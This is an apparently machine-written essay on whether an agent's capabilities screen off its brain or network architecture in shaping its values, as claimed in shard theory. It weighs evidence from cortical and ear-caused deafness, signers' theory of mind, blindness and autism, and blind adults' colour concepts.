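# Do an agent's capabilities screen off its architecture in shaping what it comes to value?

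## The claim and how it can be tested

Shard theory is an account of how learning agents, whether people, animals or AI systems, come to value things. Its main developers were Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They and their colleagues set it out mainly in a series of online essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). Some supporters have concluded from it that the design of a brain or network matters rather little for the values the learner ends up with. In its most careful form, the conclusion is that once we know what an agent can perceive, learn and do, and what rewards it, knowing how its brain or network produces those abilities tells us little more about what it will come to value.

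The claim matters a lot to shard theorists because they use people as evidence about AI. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* counts both humans and trained models among the systems the theory should cover, and one of the essays by Pope and colleagues is titled "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want of it). Brains and artificial networks have very different designs. If design had a large influence of its own on values, how a child comes to care about a friend would be a poor guide to how a network comes to care about anything.

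### Shard theory and its sixth thesis

In this theory, a value is a lasting influence on an agent's choices, towards or away from something the agent represents. These influences are the "shards" that give the theory its name, and each is active only in some situations. They form through reinforcement. A reinforcement signal is a built-in response, such as pleasure at sweetness or the training reward of an AI model, that strengthens whatever led to it. A reinforcement event occurs when the signal fires and changes the agent.

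*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from CHAI, Turner's institute, illustrates the steps with a friend's smile. When a person sees the friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then assigns credit by strengthening the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, which makes similar thoughts likelier in future. The result is a "friendship-shard", which pushes the person to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby. The person now cares about the friend rather than the burst of reward that led to the caring.

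In making this claim, Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out more or less random and learns by predicting its own inputs, while a small set of genetically fixed circuits deeper in the brain supplies the reinforcement. Turner has also argued that the genome cannot access the concepts a brain will later learn. If the learning part of the brain begins without content, the content has to come from experience, so someone who holds these assumptions could easily conclude that architecture matters little.

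In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan condensed the theory into nine theses. The sixth is that value formation is very path dependent and "relatively architecture independent". Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of experiences, not only on their total. Architecture means the way capabilities are implemented, in brain tissue and wiring or in a network's design. To illustrate architecture independence, Chan compares a large transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a large convolutional network, an older design common in image recognition. If both are trained on the same data in the same order, they should arrive at qualitatively similar values.

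Chan was not a member of the group around Pope and Turner, warned readers of possible misrepresentations, and wrote only that shard theorists "sometimes" make this claim, so it is somewhat unclear how firmly they hold it. Chan also called the claim very controversial, since many machine learning researchers hold that networks need the right inductive biases (tendencies to generalize one way rather than another from the same data) to develop anything like human values.

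Chan was confused about whether the thesis is true. Different designs seem to reach comparable capabilities at similar scales, which supports it. As evidence against it, Chan cited work on small networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers as waves of various frequencies. A one-layer transformer used three to five frequencies, while a simpler two-layer network with about as many parameters used up to fifty. Chan expected differences of this kind to affect how networks generalize. That is a fair worry, but a network that adds numbers has nothing one would call a value, and agents that compute in different ways may still come to value the same things.

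Chan had argued that training for reward selects for agents that pursue reward. In the comments under Chan's list, Turner objected that nobody can conclude this without knowing the mechanism of learning, and a reader who agreed with Turner added that an agent's behaviour outside training depends strongly on the architecture. That second claim is in tension with the sixth thesis. Both can be true only if "relatively" weakens the thesis considerably, or if the thesis holds certain other things constant. A later exchange clarified what those things might be.

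### The human with a dog's brain

That exchange took place in the comments on Rishika Bose's essay *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024). Bose, who had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science, posted it under the username ErisApprentice and answered comments as Rishika. Most of the essay compares shard theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. On the sixth thesis, Bose wrote that dogs are fairly intelligent and have most of the same brain parts as people, but a dog with a human's experiences would probably have quite different values from a human's.

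A commenter named Martin objected that dogs and people have very different experiences, partly because they have different bodies. People have no tail to chase, which seems enough to explain why they do not value chasing one. Martin also doubted that the comparison made sense, since nobody can give a dog a human's experiences and leave it a dog. Even the part of a dog's brain that handles smell would shrink if the dog had only a human nose.

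In the comments under *Shard Theory*, Bose then offered Martin a cleaner case: a human with a dog's brain somehow implanted. Martin had named arguing persuasively as a value that people learn, perhaps from talking a parent into another cookie as children. Bose replied that a dog's brain lacks the circuits for language, so this person would probably never speak, let alone argue. Bose suggested that the person's values would surely differ from other people's in some respect.

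Martin agreed that they would, for two reasons. First, dogs probably have different built-in responses to the taste and smell of food, so the hybrid would come to love different foods. Second, even if the hybrid had human responses as well as a human body, its dog brain would leave it with many cognitive weaknesses. It might never learn to read, and then it would not have the rewarding experiences that reading brings or come to value reading. But Martin wrote that learning an agent's capabilities "largely screens off its brain architecture". For example, Martin argued that any influence deafness has on a person's values is the same whether the defect is in the ear or in the brain. Martin had earlier made the same prediction about people who grow up unable to walk, whether because of a different brain or a different body. Likewise, the hybrid would probably have values much like those of a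 disabled human with similar cognitive abilities.

This is considerably narrower than the sixth thesis as worded, as Martin acknowledged. Martin said that architecture independence holds only when capabilities and reinforcement signals are held constant, and that the short wording may mislead readers who extend it from AI to animals and people. Bose thought the remaining disagreement was "just a matter of scale". That may be right, but evidence can still settle a disagreement about scale if the claim is exact enough.

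### What screening off means

B screens off A from V if, once we know B, learning A no longer changes the probability of V. For example, a grandmother's genes help predict a child's eye colour, but they add nothing once we know both parents' genes, because whatever the grandmother passed on came through a parent.

For the present claim, let V be the agent's having some particular value, C its capabilities, R its reinforcement signals and A its architecture. The claim is then

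P(V | C, R, A) = P(V | C, R)

with the environment held fixed on both sides. On the left stands the probability that the agent has the value, given its capabilities, its signals and its architecture. On the right stands the same probability without the architecture. Martin's "largely" turns the equals sign into an approximate one. The environment has to stay fixed because children with damaged brains may, for instance, spend more time in hospital than other children, and hospitals can shape what a child cares about whatever the state of the child's brain.

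Martin's two reasons correspond to two causal routes. In the first, architecture affects capabilities, capabilities affect which reinforcement events an agent encounters, and those events build its values, as with the hybrid who never reads. In the second, architecture affects the reinforcement signals that determine which events are rewarding, which is how the hybrid gets its taste in food. Nobody in the exchange disputed either route. Martin's claim rules out a sizeable influence that bypasses both, where two agents with the same abilities and reinforcement signals go through the same events but learn different things from them because their brains or networks have different inductive biases.

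The claim is therefore compatible with the strong heritability of many human values, which critics have held against shard theory, because genes could produce that pattern entirely by varying people's abilities and built-in pleasures. It is also compatible with path dependence. If the same experiences in a different order lead to different values, two agents of identical design may come to value very different things, and C and R will predict V poorly. Screening off requires only that adding architecture to C and R does not improve the prediction.

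Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of deaf people who learn a sign language early in life hold some value, compared with 40% of those who learn it late, and that 90% of people with deafness from the ear learn early, compared with 30% of people with deafness from the brain. This example assumes that early signing stands for everything about a person's capabilities that matters, and that signals and environment are the same for everyone. If capabilities screen off architecture, the 80% and 40% rates apply whatever the cause of deafness. The value is then held by 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of people with deafness from the ear and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% of people with deafness from the brain. There is no such difference between the groups among people who began signing at the same stage.

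If both rates for brain-deaf people were instead 20 points lower, at 60% of early signers and 20% of late ones, their overall share would fall to 32%, 44 points below the ear-deaf group. Early signing accounts for 24 of those points. The other 20 remain among both early and late signers, so screening fails.

| Invented case | Sign early | Early signers with the value | Late signers with the value | All with the value |
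|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear-deaf | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Brain-deaf, screening holds | 30% | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Brain-deaf, rates 20 points lower | 30% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Brain-deaf, rates 20 points higher | 30% | 100% | 60% | 72% |

In the last row, raising the two rates by 20 points brings the brain-deaf group to 72%, only four points from the ear-deaf group. A researcher who compared the groups as wholes would report that they have nearly the same values and take this as support for screening off, a claim that is badly wrong in this case. Whether the groups differ or look alike overall therefore doesn't show whether screening off holds. The test has to compare people with the same capabilities, which is hard to arrange.

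### How finely to describe a capability

Testing the claim first requires deciding what to include in C, the agent's capabilities. A capability is something an agent can perceive, learn or do, described without saying what produces it. If C were detailed enough to include how the agent would change after any given event, two agents with the same C would by definition learn the same things from the same events. C would then include inductive bias, leaving architecture nothing to add, and the claim would be true only because of how we defined C.

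A description of capabilities can also be too coarse. "Cannot hear" and "has average intelligence" each cover people with very different abilities, and some of those differences will correlate with differences in the brain. Architecture will then improve predictions of values simply because it carries information about abilities that the description left out. A critic could always get this result by choosing a coarse description, so it would be very weak evidence against the claim.

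The claim has content only if capabilities are described at a level of detail between these extremes, and that level should not be chosen to suit one side of the argument. One reasonable rule is to choose the description that best predicts what agents can do, before looking at what they want. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) offers a model from AI evaluation. Most interesting tasks call on several capabilities at once, so a single success or failure is hard to interpret. An agent that fails to fetch a hidden object, for example, may have forgotten where it was or may be unable to find the way. The paper's method uses many tasks that vary in features such as the length of the delay and the difficulty of the route, then infers from the pattern of results which separate capabilities most likely produced it.

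The method correctly recovered the profiles of artificial agents whose abilities the researchers had set by hand. They then applied it to networks trained by reinforcement and to children playing in the same virtual environment, and the profiles predicted performance on new tasks better than overall scores did. A test of screening off needs profiles like these, which describe a child and a network in the same terms. But they cover only a handful of abilities in a game, and nobody knows how many a profile would need to include to capture everything about a person's abilities that bears on values. Most of the human evidence includes far fewer measures, such as a hearing test, a vocabulary score and perhaps the age at which someone learned a language.

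Values form over years, so the C in the formula has to be a history of capabilities. Two adults may sign equally well today, but if one has signed since infancy and the other only since the age of twelve, their abilities were very different while their values were forming.

### What matching on ability can do

Suppose we settle on a description and look for people who fit it, some with ordinary brains and some with damaged ones. This search can distort the comparison. A child who became fluent in language despite brain damage may have done so only because of unusual support, such as devoted parents or an exceptional teacher. Without that support, the child would not be in the sample. A child with an intact brain would not have needed it to become fluent.

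Invented numbers again show how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all children receive unusual support, whatever the state of their brains. Among deaf children with intact brains, 90% become fluent signers with or without it. Among those with brain damage, 60% become fluent with support and 10% without. Half of the fluent children with intact brains will then have had support, compared with six in seven of the fluent children with brain damage. Suppose also that support itself affects values, so that 70% of the children who had it come to hold some value, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Among the fluent children, 50% of those with intact brains and about 64% of those with brain damage will then hold the value. This produces a 14-point gap between people of equal ability and different brains, even though architecture affected their values only through their upbringing and their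 selection into the sample.

Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes (the brain and upbringing) meet in one effect (fluency). Selecting cases by the effect creates a link between causes that had none. The bias can either hide a real difference or create a false one. Researchers can avoid it by also holding upbringing fixed, as the definition of screening off requires, but they need a record of each patient's upbringing to do so, and studies of rare brain conditions usually have only a few patients with incomplete histories.

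Values also affect capabilities. Someone who loves reading reads more and becomes better at it. Two people with the same reading score may therefore be a keen reader with weak aptitude and an indifferent reader with strong aptitude, so matching people on the score also selects partly on the value being studied. Abilities measured early, before the value has formed, are safer to match on than those measured in adulthood.

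Experiments on artificial networks escape most of this, since the researcher can choose the design and fix the data.

### From concepts to values

The remaining difficulty concerns V, because psychologists have studied what blind or deaf people know, and how they sort and represent it, in much more depth than what they want. The research on what they know is evidence about concepts, the learned categories an agent uses to represent the world and draw inferences. It bears on values only if values attach to concepts.

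Shard theorists say that they do. Chan's second thesis is that shards generally care about concepts in the agent's model of the world. A baby who likes juice comes to be drawn to juice as the baby understands it, rather than to a pattern of sensations on the tongue. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz independently argues for a related and in one way stronger view, that part of valuing lies in the representation itself.

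Aronowitz starts from reinforcement learning, where a reward is a single number that arrives at a moment in time, without a label for what was good about that moment. To plan, the agent must divide the world's endless detail into a manageable set of situations and options, which Aronowitz calls the state space. It must do this before it can learn which options tend to be rewarded in which situations. Two friends playing tic-tac-toe may divide the game differently. One may track the position of the marks and the running score, while the other also tracks the opponent's winces. They will then play differently even if they are alike in every other respect.

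Aronowitz accepts that for some artificial agents, the division merely reflects what the agent wants. If an engineer builds a robot to get out of hedge mazes quickly, the goal and the amount of computation required together determine which division is best, and someone who knew the goal would learn nothing more about the robot's values from its map. But the ways people divide up events have sources besides their current goals. Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. She still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans a meal, and sometimes eats a different dinner because of it, though her present convictions did not produce the question. Language also seems to matter. In one experiment, people watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to mark a new event when someone changed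 direction and German speakers did not, in line with how their languages use verbs of motion. Since these divisions affect choices and do not follow from a person's present rewards, Aronowitz concludes that they partly constitute what the person values. On this view, Masha is ambivalent about her old life, and has not merely been slow to update her habits.

The experiment, though, is about how people divide up films, and Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for past values in the way people now divide possibilities. Also, if a value is an influence towards or away from something, Masha's habit of asking "meat or dairy?" may reasonably be called the trace of a value rather than a value itself, because it influences her choices without clearly favouring either answer. Even if the argument succeeds only in part, it is useful here as long as reward alone does not determine an object of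 value and the agent's way of representing the world has to supply one.

Evidence about concepts can therefore count against the claim more strongly than it can support it. An agent cannot have a value about something it has no concept of. If two architectures with the same capabilities and experiences formed different concepts, they would differ in what they could come to value, which would count against screening off. Shared concepts would be much weaker evidence for the claim. Aronowitz points out that a person must have heard of jai alai to wonder whether to play it, but may know the game well and never wonder.

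## Deafness and blindness caused by the sense organ or by the brain

Deafness, Martin's own example, is hard to test. We would need to compare people born deaf because of the ear with people of otherwise similar abilities born deaf because of the brain. There are many people in the first group but almost none in the second, because of the way the brain handles sound.

### Where deafness arises

Hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, turn vibrations into nerve signals. The auditory nerve carries these signals to the brainstem, and they pass through several relay stations before reaching the primary auditory cortex, a small area in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. A fault anywhere on this route can make someone deaf.

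Cruz-Sanabria, Ragoni and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical Deafness in Children*, describe three tests that together locate the cause of deafness. The first picks up faint sounds that a healthy cochlea gives off. The second records the electrical response of the auditory nerve and brainstem to sound, and the third records the response of the cortex. If the hair cells are damaged, the cochlea usually stops giving off sounds. If the auditory nerve is at fault, those sounds may be normal but the brainstem response is not. In cortical deafness, only the third test gives an abnormal result.

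Each ear sends signals to both halves of the brain, as *A Case of Cortical Deafness due to Bilateral Heschl Gyrus Infarct* explains, so damage on one side rarely causes deafness. Cortical deafness usually requires damage to the auditory cortex on both sides or to a bottleneck deeper in the brain, and injuries that extensive tend to destroy much else. Even then, *Preservation of Auditory P300-Like Potentials in Cortical Deafness* describes the deafness as typically transient.

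Cruz-Sanabria and colleagues screened 340 articles for cases in children and found five. Only one of the five had brain damage from birth, and he was also blind and had seizures and spastic paralysis of all four limbs. One girl responded to sounds until she caught meningitis at five months, and the other three lost their hearing between the ages of 15 months and 17 years. There may be more cases, since hearing tests for infants at high risk generally check the ear and the brainstem but not the cortex.

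The paper adds a sixth case, a seven-year-old girl who probably had strokes on both sides of the brain around the time of birth. She had cerebral palsy on one side of her body and slurred speech. From about age two she received speech therapy that relied on hearing, but it helped little, and at seven she understood about as many words as a toddler. Her doctors then found a normal brainstem response and no response from the cortex, and switched to three weeks of intensive sign language teaching. She learned new signs after two to four repetitions, combined them into sentences and used them with her trainer and her main caregiver.

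Her case shows how the cause of deafness can matter through its effect on capabilities, which the claim allows. Because the fault was in her cortex, nobody gave her a language she could perceive until she was seven. A standard hearing test would probably have found a fault in the ear much sooner. Her case would count against the claim only if she differed from an ear-deaf child who also began signing at seven and had the same difficulties with movement, and nobody has made that comparison.

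### Children who hear but stop understanding speech

Landau-Kleffner syndrome is a less extreme case. Children with this rare condition lose the ability to understand speech, usually between the ages of three and seven, although their ears work. The likely cause is epileptic activity in the part of the cortex that processes speech. Many recover. Across four group studies compiled in *How Encephalopathy Impacts Language Ability*, 16 of 30 patients had normal or only mildly affected language as adults, while seven had severe difficulties.

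Sign language is an obvious alternative for those who don't recover quickly. Perez and Davidoff (2001), in *Sign language in childhood epileptic aphasia (Landau-Kleffner syndrome)*, followed a boy who could neither understand nor produce speech from age three and a half until seven. He began learning sign language at six, and at thirteen and a half he signed as well as a child born deaf because of a fault in the inner ear or auditory nerve. His speech had also returned, and Perez and Davidoff think signing may have hastened this.

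Sieratzki, Calvert and colleagues (2001), in *Accessibility of spoken, written, and sign language in Landau-Kleffner syndrome*, studied a 26-year-old man who fell ill at five and never recovered spoken English. At thirteen he learned British Sign Language, which became by far his most efficient way to communicate. Speech still strongly activated the auditory cortex on both sides of his brain, though he understood little of it. When he watched signing, the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet responded strongly, but only in the right hemisphere. Most signers rely heavily on the left hemisphere, so his brain may have processed signing in an unusual way. He was also left-handed, which makes unusual language organization more likely regardless of his illness.

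These two cases suggest that a brain unable to make sense of speech can still support a full language, and that the resulting ability may resemble that of a signer whose deafness comes from the ear. Some children with the syndrome have trouble with the grammar of written and signed sentences, but profoundly deaf children make similar mistakes, so growing up without usable speech may be enough to cause the problem, whatever the state of the cortex.

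The review *Sign language in Landau-Kleffner syndrome* (2009) found that signing brought some children out of isolation but that others never took it up, sometimes because they or their families felt ambivalent about the deaf world. This ambivalence comes close to a difference in values between people deaf from different causes, but a child who has spoken for five years with hearing parents and friends has a reason to feel it that is unrelated to how the cortex works. Someone who lost their hearing at five through ear damage might well feel the same.

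The children also differ from most deaf children in other ways. *Continuous Spike–Waves during Slow Sleep Today* lists hyperactivity, aggression, anxiety and sometimes autism-like symptoms among the problems that commonly accompany the condition, and reports that 19 of 29 children in one study had language disorders before they lost speech. Children who sign successfully are probably also more likely to appear in published case reports than those who don't. The cases therefore show that equal ability is possible with a different brain, but are weak evidence of how common it is.

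### Early and late signers

Much larger studies have examined how deafness affects theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. They mostly use false-belief tests. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns, which requires understanding that Sally still believes it is where she left it. Hearing children generally pass at about age four, according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*.

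*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews several decades of this research. In the first major study, Peterson and Siegal tested 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children, whose average age was ten years and seven months. Only 35% passed both versions of the test, but the two children who had deaf, signing parents did well.

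Peterson and Siegal followed up this clue by comparing native signers, who had a deaf signer at home, with late signers, whose families were hearing. They also tested deaf children who had grown up with speech. Meristo and colleagues later gave older children in Estonia and Sweden a harder set of eight tasks on beliefs and emotions.

| Group | Children | Mean age | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
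| Australia: native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 of 3 |
| Australia: deaf children raised with speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 of 3 |
| Australia: late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 of 3 |
| Australia: hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 of 3 |
| Estonia: native signers, bilingual school | 11 | 12 years 10 months | 6.59 of 8 |
| Estonia: native signers, speech-based school | 13 | 11 years 9 months | 4.46 of 8 |
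| Estonia: late signers, bilingual school | 16 | 12 years 1 month | 4.44 of 8 |
| Sweden: late signers, bilingual school | 21 | 12 years 4 months | 4.98 of 8 |
| Estonia and Sweden: hearing children | 26 | 10 years 9 months | 6.56 of 8 |

Access to language predicts these scores much better than hearing loss does. The Australian native and late signers were both severely to profoundly deaf, but the native signers passed nearly twice as many tasks. The children raised with speech had milder hearing loss than the native signers and did no better.

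But early access to language isn't enough. The Estonian native signers who attended a school that taught through speech and lipreading scored no better than late signers. A person's present level of language isn't enough to predict their score either. Teachers in Australia rated the language of the three deaf groups about equally, yet the groups' scores were far apart. The ratings were crude, but this is what we would expect if the history of a capability matters as well as its current level.

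Studies with fewer verbal demands make it less likely that the late signers simply misunderstood the questions. Meristo and Surian describe one in which researchers tracked where children looked while waiting for a character to search for something. Nine native signers and 24 hearing children anticipated the search correctly more often than chance, while 13 deaf children of hearing parents did not. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites other studies in which deaf children's vocabulary, and their grasp of sentences such as "John thinks that it is raining", predicted their performance even on tests that used very little language.

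Among 94 deaf college students in one study, however, those who had signed from birth did no better on advanced tests than the others, and the age at which students learned to sign did not predict their scores. Only nine of the students were native signers. Meristo and Surian also point out that hearing students did better on some of the factual control questions too, and that the tests were probably in written English, which may have favoured them.

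Native and late signers also tend to differ in the cause of their deafness, a problem that matters more for screening off. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, while deaf children of hearing parents are deaf for more varied reasons, including infections and premature birth, which can also harm the brain. The two groups score similarly on non-verbal intelligence tests, so brain damage is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them, but it could still contribute.

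### Signers of a new language

Evidence from Nicaragua avoids this problem. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. When a centre for special education in Managua brought many deaf children together, they began to create a sign language. Children who arrived later learned it and made it richer. Signers of different generations therefore grew up with different amounts of language, for reasons unrelated to what had made them deaf.

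Pyers and Senghas followed adolescent and adult signers for two years in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*. Adults who had learned only the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the false-belief test. Those whose language developed during the study also improved on the test. This is strong evidence because each person's hearing and cause of deafness stayed the same while their language changed. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* cautions that nobody had tested these adults with eye tracking, which might have revealed an understanding they couldn't express.

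Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 students at a school for deaf people on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast, all with hearing parents. Ten of the 11 who began signing by age ten passed the theory of mind test, compared with four of the 11 who began between ages 12 and 33. The late learners were on average ten years older when tested, and years of signing did not predict success.

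Morgan and Kegl also asked everyone to retell a short cartoon about a man who sees a woman drop a bundle of banknotes and argues with himself about whether to return it. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states in the story. Early learners mentioned an average of 6.55 and late learners 5.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who failed the false-belief test often left out deception and ignorance, but many could describe wanting the money, hesitating and deciding. This result is more relevant to values than the false-belief scores, because it suggests that people who learn language late can still think about much of what others want, even if learning late makes false beliefs hard for them to follow.

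In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied four deaf adults who had never learned a shared language and communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had largely invented. In one task, participants chose the fullest of several plates of cookies, discovered that its cookies were fake, and then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. None of the four predicted the plate of fake cookies, but three of six first-generation Nicaraguan signers and four of eight hearing adults with little or no schooling did. In a second task, with a key hidden in a matchbox, the four failed again, while one of the six signers and three of the eight hearing adults passed.

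The four adults had ordinary social lives and could easily say what another person saw from across a table. Years of watching people had apparently not given them an understanding of false belief. But half of the hearing adults also failed, even though they'd had a full language from birth, so language isn't the only thing that matters. Schooling, or at least practice with this sort of puzzle, may also help.

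These studies support an important part of Martin's argument. Much of deafness's effect on theory of mind comes from reduced access to language, and deaf children with good access are largely unaffected. But hearing and language are both capabilities in the sense used here. The studies show that a detailed description of capabilities predicts theory of mind better than "cannot hear" does. Hardly any of the participants were known to be deaf because of the brain, so the studies don't rule out that knowing the brain's design would improve the prediction further.

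### Blindness and autism

Blindness can also originate in the eye, the optic nerve or the visual areas of the brain. The direct test would match children whose eyes don't work with children whose visual cortex is damaged. Rates of autism by cause of blindness are a less direct test, because most of the causes compared are conditions of the eye and optic nerve, some of which affect the rest of the brain more than others.

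Autism is much commoner in blind children than in sighted ones. *Blindness and Autism* cites reports that at least a third of blind children meet the criteria. *Visual Autism* gives figures from a study of blind children born in Sweden over a decade:

| Cause of blindness | Children with autism |
|---|---|
| Optic nerve hypoplasia (an underdeveloped optic nerve) | 70% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity (abnormal blood vessels in the retinas of babies born early) | 58% |
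| Very small or missing eyes | 44% |
| Leber's congenital amaurosis (an inherited disease of the retina) | 36% |

The rates clearly differ, though they should be similar if blindness had the same effect whatever its cause and these children were otherwise alike. A defender of screening off would reply that the children are not otherwise alike. Optic nerve hypoplasia often comes with malformations elsewhere in the brain, and premature birth can injure the brain as well as the retina. Such damage may impair language, memory or movement. If it does, the groups differ in capability, and screening off does not imply equal rates.

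Older research fits this reply. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* reports that Chase found a strong relationship between autism-like symptoms and neurological abnormalities in 246 people with retinopathy of prematurity. Chess studied 243 children whose mothers had caught rubella in pregnancy and concluded that brain damage was the common factor in those with autism. But we would expect the same findings if architecture influenced values independently of capabilities. To separate the two views, a study would have to compare children with different causes of blindness but the same early abilities, and see whether the gap between 70% and 36% disappears.

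Autism is also an imperfect measure of values, because a diagnosis depends partly on what a child can communicate as well as on restricted interests, which do concern what the child pursues. Doctors may also miss autism in blind children. *Autism and Visual impairment* describes a tendency to concentrate on whichever condition seems more serious. If doctors look harder for autism in children with optic nerve hypoplasia because they know the two are linked, that could explain some of the difference in autism rates between causes of blindness.

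None of these studies compares what people deaf or blind from different causes come to value. The closest is Perez and Davidoff's comparison of two signers, one who had lost speech because of a problem in his brain and one deaf from birth because of a problem in the inner ear or auditory nerve. They signed equally well, but the tests covered only signing, not things such as which friends they sought out or what they wanted to do with their lives.

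## What people born blind know about colour and sight

Studies of blind people's concepts show how much a person can learn about something without the sense that detects it. We need to know this before we can describe a blind person's capabilities. But we can't use these studies to learn whether the cause of blindness matters, because researchers usually recruit only people whose blindness comes from the eye or the optic nerve, and exclude anyone with brain damage.

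Colour is the hardest case because, unlike size and shape, it has no counterpart in touch or hearing. John Locke concluded in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that no explanation could give a person born blind the idea of colour. He described a blind man who, after much study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke also argued, as Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" while supposing that the word described their texture. David Hume held that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions, so someone who had never had the impression could not have the idea. Early educational psychologists went further and called blind people's talk of colour and light "verbalisms", because they thought the words meant nothing to the speaker.

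Locke and Hume used "idea" to mean something close to a mental image. People born blind have never experienced red, but they may still have a concept of it that they can reason with. This matters here because without such a concept, they cannot value or dislike anything for its colour.

### Kelli and the colour wheel

In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied young blind children, including a four-year-old called Kelli. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) reports that when someone told Kelli to look, she held out her hands. When someone asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket, where it was still within reach. She seems to have understood that her mother's way of looking differed from her own. She also knew that colours were properties of physical things, and that sighted people could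 perceive them but she could not.

A few years earlier, Marmor (1978) had tested colour concepts more formally in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*. Sixteen students who had been totally blind since early infancy ranked all 36 pairs of nine colours from most to least similar, using cards that each named one pair in braille. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns such rankings into a map on which similar items lie close together.

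The sighted students' map was a colour wheel, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. The blind students' map was also a circle, with the colours in the same order except that gold and yellow were swapped, as were purple and violet.

The circle describes the blind students better as a group than as individuals. It accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44% in the blind students'. It explained more than half the variation for every sighted student but for only seven of the 16 blind students, and just 8% for one blind student. An earlier study by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had found no circle among six blind adults, only a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones. Marmor thought a sample of six might have missed the people who knew more. Bedny and colleagues report that results since then have been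 similarly mixed, with some blind adults reproducing the circle and others making idiosyncratic judgements.

Students with higher verbal intelligence scores came closer to the circle, with a correlation of 0.65 among the blind students and 0.76 among the sighted. We would expect this of the blind students if they had pieced the circle together from language. But the sighted students could have pictured the colours, so the correlation may mostly reflect who coped well with a demanding ranking task.

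Marmor also asked the blind students how they had learned about colour. A few remembered the spectrum from science lessons. The rest mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. Five said they had thought of the rainbow or the colour wheel during the task, but their rankings did not form a better circle than the others'.

In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked blind and sighted people to group everyday things, including fruits and vegetables, by similarity. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) report in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that most of the blind participants could name the colours of the fruits and vegetables accurately but, unlike the sighted participants, did not use colour to sort them. Tests of factual knowledge would miss this difference. Kim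 and colleagues note that even blind people who knew the right colours gave them less weight. For common objects, the two groups' judgements of similarity were still very close overall, with correlations above 0.88.

This kind of difference matters on Aronowitz's view that valuing consists partly in how a person divides up the world. Two people may both know that lemons and bananas are yellow, but only one may treat that as a reason to group the fruits together. The difference isn't evidence against screening off, because the sighted participants had an ability that the blind participants lacked. But it does mean that a list of the facts people know doesn't fully describe their concepts.

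### Remembering colours and reasoning about them

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues distinguished remembering the colours of particular objects from understanding why things have the colours they do, which allows a person to predict the colour of something new. They tested 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults in three experiments, which Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

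Sighted and blind participants differed greatly in their memory of objects' colours. Participants named common colours for 54 objects in all. Nearly every sighted participant said that bananas were yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. The figures for saying that carrots were orange were about the same.

The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, and the groups largely agreed. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books. They rated natural things as more likely to share a colour than artefacts such as books and cars. But when asked how likely two people were to use an object for the same purpose, they rated artefacts higher, so they were not simply assuming that natural things are alike in every way.

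Still, a blind person might have heard many times that strawberries are red, so the second experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined visiting a remote island with an undiscovered civilisation, where they found things such as an "Enly", a green gem that the islanders use for power. They then judged how likely the next Enly was to be the same colour.

Nobody could answer this from memory. A participant could reason that gems are natural, that natural things of one kind usually get their colour from what they are made of, and that the next Enly will therefore probably be green. They might also come across a "Kanpa", a yellow device for spraying odourless chemicals around the home. Its colour doesn't help it to spray, so its maker could easily have chosen another colour for the next one.

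Blind and sighted participants both drew this distinction. With real objects, the blind group had distinguished natural things from artefacts somewhat less sharply than the sighted group, but with invented objects this difference disappeared. This suggests that both groups relied on much the same general principles, and that the sighted participants had also used their memories of real objects such as strawberries and books.

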